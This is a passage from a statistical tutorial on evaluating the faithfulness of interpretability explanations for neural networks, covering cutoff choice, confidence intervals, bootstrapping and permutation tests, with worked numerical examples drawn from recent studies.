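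Méloux and colleagues also compared seven configurations of the search on a version of Llama 3.2, using a task that requires predicting a later year than the one in the prompt. One configuration's circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit, which implies that they share three connections. The index exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits have 10 and 28 connections, so it could not exceed 10/28 = 0.36. Still, the two circuits disagreed with the full model in 20% and 19% of cases, which shows that a faithfulness score can stay nearly the same while most of the selected causes change.

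*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) takes this approach much further. It tests one model, GPT-2 small, on one task, completing sentences that contain two names. It combines published options for seven choices: the search method, the ablation method, the source of replacement activity, the output measure, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. A fixed rule turns each resulting circuit into a statement about where in the network the behavior arises and how large the circuit is.

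Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and 73.2% of pairs of these circuits led to different statements. The most common statement (41%) located the behavior in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) located it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits carry information about the model, but two competent analysts could easily report different locations.

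Holding the output measure fixed reduced the disagreement most, from 73.2% to 59.4%. Holding the ablation method fixed reduced it only to 70.1%. The same threshold rule applied to every output measure, but failure rates differed widely. Only 0.3% of analyses failed to produce a circuit under comprehensiveness, which scores the loss from removing the circuit, compared with 78% under sufficiency, which scores how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for a quarter of the planned analyses but 52% of the results.

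These studies score recovered performance, overlap between circuits and agreement between statements, so their numbers do not transfer directly to faithfulness correlations. If a different ablation method doubled every effect, the recovered logit difference would change while r, rho and tau-b stayed the same. Overlap depends on a cutoff that either includes or excludes each connection, so a tiny change near the threshold can add or remove a whole connection, while a correlation without a cutoff may hardly move. Still, these choices can change some effects relative to others, and the analyst has to compute how far that moves a particular correlation.

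### Fixing a cutoff and reporting the range

A cutoff should come from the noise in the effects, and the analyst should fix it before looking at the claimed importances. Otherwise it is too easy to settle on a value that flatters the explanation. The analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the ablation method, output measure and prompts to suit the question, and write them down.
2. Measure every effect twice and estimate the measurement error from the differences.
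3. Set the cutoff at about twice the standard error, and state that smaller effects become zero and stay in the set.
4. Compute the score at that cutoff and at every other cutoff that changes the result.
5. Report the score at the chosen cutoff together with the range.

Step 2 also shows whether the effects are reliable enough to correlate. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) computes Spearman's rho between attention heads' effects measured on two halves of its text, and calls the effects reliable at 0.6 or more, attenuated from 0.3 to 0.6, and unresolvable below 0.3. If the effects are unresolvable, a low correlation with another property of the heads is not evidence that the two are unrelated. The two measurements of the six components in the previous section have a rho of 0.65, which would just count as reliable, but with only six components that label is uncertain.

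Those two measurements differ by 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0. With d for each difference, the standard error of a single measurement is

√( Σd² / 2n ) = √( 0.0027 / 12 ) = 0.015

Averaging the two measurements gives effects of 0.485, 0.21, 0.01, 0.005, 0.015 and 0, with a standard error of 0.015/√2 = 0.011. Only components 1 and 2 exceed a cutoff of twice the standard error, about 0.021, and the explanation's rho is 0.50.

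An error estimate from six differences could easily be off by a factor of two, so the cutoff could reasonably be anywhere from 0.011 to 0.042. Rho ranges from 0.36 to 0.50 over those cutoffs. Over all cutoffs for which rho is defined, rho ranges from 0.36 to 0.77 and r from 0.82 to 0.94. Rho reaches 0.77 only with a cutoff above 0.21, which is about twenty times the standard error and too large to justify by noise. A reasonable report would be "rho = 0.50 at a cutoff of 0.021, and 0.36 to 0.50 for cutoffs between half and twice that".

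*SANEval* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, includes a scorer that flags an object as having the wrong color, shape or texture when a similarity score falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.5 before they compared the benchmark with human ratings. They then recomputed Pearson's r at five thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and got 0.135, 0.189, 0.204, 0.175 and 0.142. The correlation was highest at 0.5 but weak at all five thresholds, so the conclusion does not depend on the choice.

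An alternative to a single cutoff is to leave some causes undecided. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat a circuit search on many random subsets of the data. They include a component if it appears in nearly all the resulting circuits, exclude it if it appears in almost none, and otherwise make no decision. Their guarantee is that, with high confidence, a decision to include or exclude a component stays the same under any combination of up to r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

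r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

τ is the required level of agreement, and p is the probability of deleting each example from a subset. When both are 0.9, the guarantee covers four changes, but each search uses only about a tenth of the data.

Their guarantee applies to circuits, but an analyst can apply the idea to a correlation. Component 5 had an effect of 0 in one measurement and 0.03 in the other, so it is a natural candidate for "undecided". Setting its effect to zero gives a rho of 0.50, and keeping its average of 0.015 gives 0.36.

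Mahale computes no p-values across the 15,840 combinations because they form a designed grid, not a random sample. For the same reason, the range from 0.36 to 0.50 across cutoffs is not a confidence interval. It shows how much the score depends on the cutoff, but not how much it would change with new prompts or different causes.

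## Putting an interval on the score

The standard formulas for a confidence interval assume that repeating the study would draw a new random sample of causes. With four to twenty causes, they give very wide intervals, and even these are often wrong because of zeros and outliers. Better intervals are available when the causes stay the same and only the measurements or the examples change.

### Two formulas

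Pearson's r cannot exceed 1, so when the true correlation is high, estimates from small samples crowd together just below 1 and trail off toward zero. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by stretching the scale:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

On the new scale, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. The 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and each end converts back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1). For the six components, r = 0.85 becomes z = 1.256, and 1.96/√3 = 1.132, so the interval for r runs from 0.12 to 0.98.

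The interval is widest when r is zero. The next table shows how far it then extends on each side.

| Causes (n) | 95% half-width around zero | A cause set of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | The concepts in a typical stereotyping question |
| 6 | 0.81 | The running example |
| 10 | 0.63 | The concepts in a typical medical question |
| 20 | 0.44 | A random draw of autoencoder features |
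| 116 | 0.18 | The full pool those features came from |

With four causes, an r of zero is compatible with almost any true correlation. The formula gives no interval for three causes, because it divides by zero, or for an r of exactly 1 or −1, because z is infinite.

*Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) keeps Fisher's method for Spearman's rho but multiplies the standard error by √(1 + rho²/2). In the running example, rho is 0.72, so the factor is 1.12 and the interval runs from −0.35 to 0.97. For Kendall's tau-a, which divides C − D by the number of all pairs, tied or not, the paper replaces the standard error with √(0.437/(n − 4)). The six components have a tau-a of 7/15 = 0.47, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.89.

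Fisher's formula assumes that the two lists come from a bivariate normal distribution, in which both variables follow bell curves and are linearly related. The formulas for rho and tau-a also work if the data would become bivariate normal after stretching or squeezing either scale without changing the order. In Bonett and Wright's simulations of such data, their interval for rho contained the true value in 94% to 96% of samples, but the smallest samples had 20 observations. For Pearson's r, they repeat older advice to use Fisher's interval only with 25 or more observations.

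They also calculate how many observations an interval of a given width requires. At a correlation of 0.5, a 95% interval with a total width of 0.3 requires 99 observations for Pearson's r and 111 for Spearman's rho. At a correlation of 0.7, the requirements fall to 49 and 60, which is still far more causes than most sets contain.

### Six values, mostly zeros

Neither interval for the running example is reliable, even as a rough guide, because neither the claims (0.9, 0.3 and four zeros) nor the effects look like draws from a bell curve. Bonett and Wright conclude from a review of earlier work that this matters little for r when the two variables are unrelated, but that when they are related, heavy tails (a few values much further out than a bell curve would produce) can seriously change how much r varies. Measured effects usually have heavy tails, since a few components produce most of the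 effect. Adding causes does not fix this, because the formula's standard error stays wrong at any sample size.

The formula for rho doesn't apply when values are tied. Four identical claims stay identical however the scale is stretched, so they can't be treated as draws from a continuous distribution.

The formulas also treat every component with no claim and no effect as new evidence. Adding twenty such components raises r to 0.88 and narrows Fisher's interval from 0.12–0.98 to 0.76–0.95, although the researcher has learned nothing new about the explanation. Removing component 1 from the original set instead gives r = −0.15 and an interval from −0.91 to 0.84. The original interval lies entirely above zero because of this one component, which a reader could not tell from the interval alone.

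### Bootstrapping the causes

The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. The analyst draws n causes at random from the original n, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the correlation for this resample, then repeat both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results span the percentile interval. The method doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve, which makes it tempting for data like these.

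Six components can be drawn in only 6⁶ = 46,656 ways, so the full set of results can be computed exactly:

| Pearson's r in the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| Undefined | 9% |
| Negative | 17% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 59% |
| Exactly 1 | 15% |

A third of the resamples omit component 1. In those, r is undefined if all the claims are equal. Otherwise, r is negative if component 2 is present and exactly 1 if it is missing. Without the undefined resamples, the percentile interval runs from −0.42 to 1. These limits mostly reflect which of two or three components a resample happened to include.

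*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains why this happens. The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population, but a small sample may represent it poorly. The method does worst with statistics that depend on a few observations, as r does here. Drawing more resamples would not help, because it removes only the randomness of resampling, and the table above has none.

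The guide also warns that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. For a mean, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.91 for six causes. For the very smallest samples, it suggests considering added assumptions, such as a smooth distribution, instead of bootstrapping. That doesn't help much here, because half of the measured effects are zero and a smooth distribution would have no ties.

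### When the causes are the whole population

All these intervals assume that the causes are a sample, but often a study includes every cause of interest. A question has only so many concepts, an agent's run has only so many steps, and a researcher can ablate every attention head in a small network. The guide's general rule is to resample in the same way as the study sampled. Repeating a study that includes every cause would change only the measured effects, since the causes would be the same.

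The interval then has to cover measurement noise alone. If every effect has the same independent standard error s, and the claims are exact, the standard error of r is approximately

s · √(1 − r²) / √( Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The effects of the six components, averaged over the two invented measurements, have a standard error of about 0.011. The explanation's r on these averages is 0.83, and their squared deviations sum to 0.192. The standard error of r is therefore 0.011 · 0.56 / 0.44 = 0.014, and the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.85. Fisher's formula gives 0.05 to 0.98 for the same r.

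The narrow interval applies only to how well the explanation matches the true effects of these six components on prompts like those measured. Its accuracy also depends on the estimate of s. If the true error were twice as large as estimated, the interval would be 0.77 to 0.88.

Rho is less stable under the same noise. If no effects tie, components 1 and 2 keep the top two places, and rho depends only on which of the remaining four places component 3 takes. The possible values are 0.17, 0.34, 0.51 and 0.68, and noise of this size can easily produce any of them. An analyst can find such a range by repeatedly adding random errors of size s to the effects and recomputing the score each time. Each recomputation has to include any rounding or cutoff used in the score.

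### Resampling whole examples

A study with many examples can estimate the average score much more precisely than the score for any single example. Suppose forty questions have five causes each, and their r values have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Fisher's interval for one question with an r of 0.40 runs from −0.75 to 0.95. The mean has a standard error of 0.45/√40 = 0.07, so its interval is 0.26 to 0.54. The interval for the mean requires no assumption about how causes are distributed within a question, because the spread between questions already includes the noise from having few causes.

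The bootstrap works here too, if the analyst resamples whole questions, keeping each question's causes together. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, plans to do this for AI agents that make regulated decisions, such as whether to grant credit. The study would compute tau-b for each decision between the steps' causal effects and what monitoring tools record, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced. It would then resample decisions. Mahale predicts that the whole interval for tau-b will lie below 0.5, but published the plan without results because no live system was available for the experiment.

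Resampling causes separately within each question brings back the problem of small samples. The bootstrap guide describes a British survey of welfare cheating that had only two people in each stratum (a subgroup sampled separately). Bootstrapping within strata would have given a standard error √(1/2) = 0.71 times the correct size, however many strata there were. With four causes per question, the corresponding factor for a mean is √(3/4) = 0.87.

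Resampling also needs a reasonable number of examples. Nadaf's three preference pairs, for example, allow only ten different resamples.

Adding questions does not remove bias from the average score. If a study draws four causes per question from a normal population with a correlation of 0.5, the average r is about 0.44, and the interval narrows around that value as questions are added. The bias depends on the number of causes, so average scores from questions with different numbers of causes are not quite comparable, even without ties.

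To compare two explanations on the same examples, the analyst should resample the per-example differences in score. Matton and colleagues repeated their stereotyping experiment with a prompt that told the models to avoid bias. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 (90% interval 0.42 to 1.00) to 0.61 (0.27 to 0.92). As with the comparison between models, the overlap does not settle whether the prompt had an effect, but an interval on the thirty differences could.

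### The same heads on many prompts

Resampling examples means something different when every example has the same causes. Suppose a researcher scores an explanation of six attention heads separately on each of a hundred prompts. If the effects are those of the running example and vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval for the mean r will be only about 0.05 wide.

As with averaged effects, that interval applies to new prompts but not to other heads. The hundred scores all reuse the same six claims, so they are not independent evidence for the explanation.

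To generalize to other heads as well, the analyst would have to resample heads and prompts together, but resampling six heads fails for the reasons above. With a large computing budget, it is often better to ablate more heads on fewer prompts.

### Matton and colleagues' hierarchical model

The intervals that Matton and colleagues report come from a hierarchical model, which estimates all the questions together and lets each one borrow information from the others. It works as follows:

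1. A first model estimates the effects. It fits the tested model's answer probabilities before and after each change to a concept. Concepts of the same category, such as identity or behavior, share an estimate of how large their effects tend to be, which steadies effects estimated from only fifty answers.
2. Within each question, the researchers standardize both lists by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The slope of the best-fitting line through the standardized points then equals Pearson's r.
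3. A second model treats each standardized claim as the question's slope times the standardized effect, plus random error. The size of that error is the same for all questions.
4. The slopes come from a normal distribution with mean μ and a standard deviation fixed at 1. Before the data, μ itself has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. A sampling algorithm finds the combinations of slopes, μ and error size that are plausible given the data. A question's score is the mean of its plausible slopes, and the dataset's score is the mean of the plausible values of μ. The 90% credible intervals come from the same values.

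One question describes a man talking softly and a woman walking around after a party, and asks who was acting calmly and reasonably. It has four concepts: what the two people did, the time, the setting and their genders. The explanations from all three tested models almost always cite what the people did and almost never cite anything else.

| Tested model | Effects of the four concepts | r by hand | Published score | 90% interval |
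|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.11, 0.02, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.28 to 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13, 0.15, 0.09, 0.55 | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.71 to 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19, 0.40, 0.15, 0.63 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.89 to 0.26 |

The hierarchical model moves the two negative scores a little over a tenth of the way toward the dataset's mean. Its main benefit is a narrower interval. Fisher's 90% interval for GPT-4o would run from −0.96 to 0.87, because the size of the errors is hard to estimate from four points alone. The hierarchical model estimates that size from all thirty questions.

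This gain depends on assumptions that are only roughly true. Standardized points lie closer to the line when the correlation is strong, so the errors cannot be equally large in every question. The second model, as described, also treats the estimated effects as exact. In the bake sale question, all three of Claude's effects round to 0.03, so r cannot be computed from the published figures. The published score is 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. That score depends on differences of less than 0.01 between effects, which standardizing scales up to match the large differences in other questions.

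The dataset intervals are harder to defend. All six extend about 0.3 below the score, whichever model or dataset they describe. Step 4 produces almost exactly this width, because the mean of thirty slopes with a standard deviation of 1 has a 90% half-width of 1.645/√30 = 0.30. But correlations can only have a standard deviation of 1 if half of them are −1 and half are 1. The fixed value is therefore the largest possible, so the intervals are probably too wide. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, they would be little more than half as wide. When adapting the method, it would be better to estimate the standard deviation from the data.

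An interval's width can depend heavily on what it estimates. For example, the five stereotyping questions with objective answers have a mean score of 0.95 with a lower limit of 0.72, so the interval extends only 0.23 below the mean despite covering far fewer questions. Matton and colleagues averaged the five question scores instead of using μ, so this interval describes only those five questions rather than all questions of the same kind, as an interval for μ would.

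The starting assumption that μ is near zero also lowers the dataset's score when there are few questions. Matton and colleagues saw this when they varied the number of questions. By a rough calculation, the score is about 82% of the observed mean with five questions and about 96% with thirty. A small study would therefore report a lower score than a large one for equally faithful explanations.

### Twenty features out of 116

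Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a rare check of how much a correlation depends on which causes are included. They correlated the sizes of SHAP scores with the sizes of steering effects, first for random draws of 20 features and then for the whole pool of 116. The figures below are Spearman correlations with steering at every token, so the full-pool value differs slightly from the 0.26 they found when steering only at the last token.

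| Features included | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw of 20 | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Ten random draws of 20, mean (standard deviation) | 0.26 (0.18) | 0.19 (0.25) |
| The 20 with the largest SHAP scores | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| All 116 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

For the linear probe, a paper with only the first draw would have reported no relation, or a slightly negative one. None of the ten draws gave a correlation closer to zero. Still, the first draw was not especially unusual. If the full pool has a rho of 0.24, Bonett and Wright's formula, adjusted for drawing 20 from only 116, gives a standard deviation of about 0.21 for such draws. The first draw is about one and a half standard deviations below the full-pool value.

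At n = 20, the interval for a rho of zero runs from −0.44 to 0.44, which is less than half of the range from −1 to 1. Xie and Al-Moubayed overstate its width when they explain the weakness of a single draw by saying that the interval spans most of that range. It covers more than half only with 15 or fewer causes. They are still right that a single draw is weak evidence, because the interval for the first draw runs from −0.51 to 0.37, which is consistent with both no relation and a moderate one.

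The ten draws for the linear probe have a 95% interval of their own, 0.15 to 0.38, which the researchers obtained by bootstrapping. It describes the average over repeated draws from the same 116 features, and more draws would make it as narrow as anyone liked. Once the full pool has a score, that average is of little interest. For generalizing to other features of the same kind, the better interval is the one around the full-pool value, which runs from 0.06 to 0.41 by Bonett and Wright's formula. It shows that the relation is probably positive but leaves its strength uncertain. (None of the single-draw correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.)

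The comparison with the 20 highest-scoring features is less clear. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn that selecting features by their SHAP scores lowers SHAP's correlation, because the selected scores span a smaller range. This is usually true when the points scatter evenly around a straight line. In their data, however, the selected features have higher correlations than the full pool with both probes. The order of the low-scoring features may be mostly noise, in which case leaving them out would raise rho. The difference could also be due to chance, since the interval around 0.36 runs from about −0.12 to 0.70. The direction of the bias is therefore unknown here, and a score from top-ranked features may not understate the method's faithfulness.

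## Testing a score by permutation

A permutation test checks whether an explanation's score could have arisen by assigning its claimed importances to the causes at random. The analyst keeps the measured effects fixed, assigns the claimed importances to the causes in every possible order, and computes the score for each. The p-value is the share of orders that score at least as high as the explanation. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution and needs no special formula for ties, so it suits small sets of causes better than the default p-values in statistical software.

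### All thirty assignments

Six numbers can be ordered in 720 ways, but four of the claims in the running example are zero, and swapping two zeros changes nothing. Assignments differ only in which component gets 0.9 and which of the other five gets 0.3. That leaves 6 × 5 = 30 distinct assignments, each covering 24 of the 720 orders.

| Component given 0.9 | Component given 0.3 | Assignments | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho |
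|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3 (the explanation) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.18 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | −0.34 | −0.14 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 2 | 3 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | 3 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
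| 4, 5 or 6 | Another of 4, 5 and 6 | 6 | −0.39 | −0.65 |

Two of the 30 assignments reach the explanation's r of 0.85, so p = 2/30 = 0.067. Three reach its rho of 0.72, so p = 0.10, and tau-b also gives 0.10. A two-sided test also counts scores equally far below zero, but no assignment scores that low, so the p-values are the same. The default formula gives 0.03 for r, less than half the exact value.

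Five of the 30 assignments have an r of at least 0.83. These are the five that put the largest claim on component 1, wherever the 0.3 goes. Random placement produces an r this high one time in six, so a high r is weak evidence here.

### The spread under the null hypothesis

For any two lists that are not constant, the variance of r over all permutations is exactly 1/(n − 1). To see why, we can subtract the mean from each list and rescale it so that its squares sum to 1. This gives u for the claims and v for the effects, and r is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ.

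1. After a random shuffle, each position is equally likely to hold any of the n values of u, so the average of uᵢ² is 1/n and the average of uᵢ is 0.
2. The values of u sum to zero, so the square of their sum is zero too. That square consists of the n squared terms, which add up to 1, and the n(n − 1) products of two different values, which must therefore add up to −1. The average of uᵢuⱼ for two different positions is −1/(n(n − 1)).
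3. The variance of r is the sum of vᵢ² times 1/n, plus the sum of vᵢvⱼ over different positions times −1/(n(n − 1)). The first sum is 1 and the second is −1, for the same reason as in step 2.
4. The total is 1/n + 1/(n(n − 1)) = 1/(n − 1).

The argument does not depend on the particular values, so it holds for raw numbers, ranks and midranks. With six causes, the standard deviation is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 for both r and rho, however many values tie.

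Ties and outliers change the shape of the distribution instead. The share of assignments at or above 0.83 is 17%, compared with about 3% for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.45. Most of the other assignments are close to zero or moderately negative. Tau-b does not follow the rule. Its standard deviation is 0.35 for six causes without ties and 0.40 in the running example.

### The smallest p-value a cause set allows

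No permutation p-value can be smaller than one divided by the number of distinct assignments. For the six components this limit is 1/30 = 0.033, even if the explanation's claims are in the best possible places. Without ties the limits are:

| Causes (n) | Orders | Smallest one-sided p | Lowest rho with p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 | None |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.90 |
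| 6 | 720 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

With four causes, only a perfect order is significant at the 5% level. Swapping two neighboring causes lowers rho to 0.80 and raises p to 0.17.

With n causes, an explanation that names only one has n distinct assignments, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/n. If there are fewer than twenty causes, it cannot be significant at the 5% level, even if it names the right one.

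### Random permutations

A computer can enumerate all 3.6 million orders of ten causes, but twenty causes have more than 10¹⁸. For larger sets the analyst draws a random sample of B permutations and counts the number b that score at least as high as the explanation. The p-value is then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The observed order counts in both the numerator and the denominator because it is one of the orders that the null hypothesis treats as equally likely. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) warns against the common shortcut b/B. With 20 permutations and a threshold of 5%, the shortcut produces false positives 2/21 = 9.5% of the time. The problem is worse when a study runs many tests. In the paper's genetics example, 30,000 tests with 1,000 permutations each would yield about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for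 multiple testing could remove them.

Permutations that tie with the observed score have to count toward b. Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz (2020) prove in *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* that the test then keeps its stated error rate for any score, even when the data contain ties. Floating-point errors can hide a tie, so the comparison needs a small tolerance. Some published recipes count only strictly higher scores and omit the added 1. For the best possible assignment of the six components, such a recipe would return a p-value of zero instead of 0.033.

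According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact if every draw comes from a different group of equivalent permutations and none comes from the observed group. Ordinary random draws can repeat, which makes the formula slightly conservative, and Phipson and Smyth found that it can be very conservative when few distinct results exist. Small cause sets have few distinct results, but the analyst can avoid the problem by enumerating all the permutations.

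### What the test assumes

The null hypothesis is that the claims are exchangeable, meaning that, given the effects, every assignment of these claims to these causes was equally likely. This is a stronger hypothesis than zero correlation. If an explanation gives extreme claims to causes with extreme effects but gets the direction wrong half the time, the correlation could be zero even though the claims carry information about the effects.

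*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for comparisons of two groups. A permutation test is exact for the "sharp" null hypothesis that the groups have identical distributions. It can reject far too often when used to test the "weak" null hypothesis that the groups share a mean or some other summary.

For correlations, the size of the error depends on

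τ² = average of (x − x̄)²(y − ȳ)² / ( variance of x · variance of y )

In large samples, r varies τ times as much across studies as it does across permutations. τ is 1 when x and y are independent, but it is larger when extreme values of both tend to fall on the same causes, and the test then rejects a true zero correlation too often. Studentizing corrects this by dividing r by an estimate of τ, recomputed for every permutation.

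*A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020) extends this remedy from Pearson's r to Spearman's rho. In simulations with 10 to 200 observations, the studentized test kept its error rate close to 5%. The ordinary permutation test's error rate was about 3.7% for one distribution with uncorrelated but dependent variables, and too high for another with heavy tails. More data did not help in either case. *The robusTest package* (2022) offers corrected tests for all three coefficients in the programming language R.

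These corrections rely on large samples and can fail with only six components. Studentizing lowers the best assignment's r from 0.998 to 0.55, because nearly all of its correlation comes from component 1. It raises the r of the assignment that swaps the two nonzero claims from 0.51 to 0.93, which ranks the swapped version above the correct one. The explanation's p-value rises from 0.067 to 0.10. Yu and Hutson's smallest simulated samples had ten observations, so there is little reason to trust the method with fewer.

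The ordinary permutation test is usually the right one when the cause set includes every cause of interest. The analyst then wants to know whether the explanation beats a random placement of its own claims, which is what the test examines. Studentizing is worth considering when the causes are a sample from a larger population and the question is whether the correlation in that population is zero.

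### Shuffling within layers

Exchangeability can fail for uninteresting reasons. Suppose components in late layers have both larger claims and larger effects than those in early layers. An explanation could then beat nearly all shuffles by giving high numbers to late layers, without distinguishing components within any layer. If the analyst shuffles claims only within each layer, every shuffle keeps the layer pattern, so the explanation has to predict differences within layers to beat most of them. The analyst can also shuffle within component types, such as attention heads and MLPs. DiCiccio and colleagues use a similar restriction when they compare classifiers, shuffling positive and negative cases separately.

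Restricted shuffling also removes the advantage that joint zeros give. If all components are shuffled, adding twenty with no claim and no effect to the running example raises the number of assignments to 26 × 25 = 650. As before, only two assignments reach the explanation's r and three reach its rho, so the p-values drop to 0.003 and 0.005 just because the explanation names none of the twenty irrelevant components.

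Suppose components 1 to 3 are attention heads and components 4 to 6 are MLPs. Shuffling within each type leaves the zeros of components 4 to 6 where they are, so only the six orders of the first three claims remain. Two of these orders reach the observed r and three reach the observed rho, so the p-values are 0.33 and 0.50. Dropping the joint zeros gives the same p-values.

Permuting only within layers leaves far fewer possible assignments. With two components per layer, each layer has only two orders, so a one-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least five layers (1/32 = 0.031).

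### Combining examples

A test over many examples can detect a relation that no single example could. The analyst shuffles the claims separately within each example, averages the resulting correlations, and repeats this thousands of times. If m independent examples have n causes each, the standard error of the mean correlation under the null hypothesis is

1 / √( m(n − 1) )

For 100 examples of four causes each, the standard error of the mean correlation is 1/√300 = 0.058, the same as for one correlation over 301 causes. A mean correlation of 0.12 would be about two standard errors above zero, although no single example could be significant unless its order were perfect. If the number of causes n varies across the m examples, the analyst adds up 1/(n − 1) over the examples, takes the square root and divides by m.

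This formula gives a rough check on the scores from Matton and colleagues' 30 stereotyping questions. With an average of 4.5 concepts per question, the standard error is at least 0.10, so even the lowest of the three models' scores, 0.56, is more than five standard errors above zero. For the medical questions, the standard error is about 0.06 and the lowest score is 0.30. These comparisons are approximate because the published scores come from a hierarchical model and are not plain means. The explanations clearly do better than random placement, but an explanation that always cited what the people in the question did, regardless of how the model answered, might also pass the test.

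This works only if each example has its own claims. When a hundred prompts share one explanation of the same six components, each shuffle has to apply to all the prompts at once, so there are still only 30 assignments.

Zhang used the combined design to test the two credit scores for the household agent. Zhang kept the measured effects and the set of scored steps fixed, shuffled the scores among those steps within each run, and compared the median within-run rho with the medians from 10,000 shuffles. The analysis used the older measurements.

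| Credit score | Runs | Median rho | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 32 | 0.114 | 0.027 to 0.168 | 0.0024 |
| Probability of the action given the outcome | 37 | 0.019 | −0.109 to 0.081 | 0.310 |

Holm's method adjusts the p-values, which for two tests means doubling the smaller one. The judge's scores are weakly related to the measured effects. The test found no significant relation for the other score, but this doesn't rule out a weak one. As Zhang notes, a significant result for one score and a nonsignificant result for the other do not show that the two scores differ in how strongly they relate to the effects.

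Zhang also points out that the judge may be responding to the type of action or the stage of the run. Steps of one type could have both higher scores and larger effects, and the shuffles would not preserve that pattern. Shuffling within action types would test this, but many runs may have too few steps of each type.

An older version of the analysis compared each run's rho with the rho from a single shuffle. The judge's median advantage was only 0.026, with an interval of −0.029 to 0.266 and a p-value of 0.39. Under the null hypothesis, a single shuffled score is as noisy as the real one, which doubles the variance of the difference and is one reason to expect a weaker result. The older version also shuffled the scores before removing steps without a measured effect. This order would not matter for a rank correlation without ties, but the judge uses only three values, so the shuffles often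 changed how many of the remaining scores were equal and sometimes made all of a run's remaining scores equal. Zhang therefore does not attribute the different outcomes to any one cause.

### Random explanations of the same size

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) applies the same logic to explanations that highlight words. It keeps only the fifth of the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the model's original prediction remains. It then repeats this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats. Because the random sets go through the same intervention, any damage caused merely by giving the model altered text affects their scores as well as the explanation's.

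In Basu and Chakraborty's worked example, a classifier gives a film review a 78% probability of being positive, and 50% with no text at all. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 72%, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the prediction. They say beating 46 of 50 random sets would indicate strong faithfulness, but their formula gives a p-value of (4 + 1) / (50 + 1) = 0.098, which is not significant at the 5% level.

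They tested seven language models on four English tasks with two attribution methods, for a total of 56 combinations. With deletion as the intervention, the average win rate was below 50% in 18 of them, and they call these explanations anti-faithful. In some film reviews, for example, the gradient-based method gave the highest importance to the word "a". But nine of the 18 win rates are between 45% and 50%, and only two are below 40%. The intervals they publish for other combinations mostly extend four to six points either way, and intervals that wide would include 50% for most of the nine.

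The intervention still affects the result when explanations are compared with random sets. Attention-based explanations of Llama 3.2 on a logical inference task had a win rate of 86.4% when the researchers deleted the other tokens, and 42.6% when they replaced them with text from other examples.

The study's results for the older model BERT illustrate how a lower limit on p-values can affect a correction for multiple tests. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value for one text is 1/101 = 0.0099. Basu and Chakraborty correct for multiple texts with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which accepts the k smallest of N p-values as significant if the largest of these is at most k/N times a chosen level, here 0.10. If they applied it to all 500 texts of a dataset together, no text could count as significant unless at least 50 (10%) did. The published shares of significant texts are consistent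 with this, since 17 of the 20 combinations of dataset and method have 0% and the other three have 11.4%, 33.2% and 57.4%. A dataset could therefore have a share of 0% even if the explanation beat every random set on dozens of texts. Using more random sets per text would lower the smallest possible p-value.

### Repeating the selection

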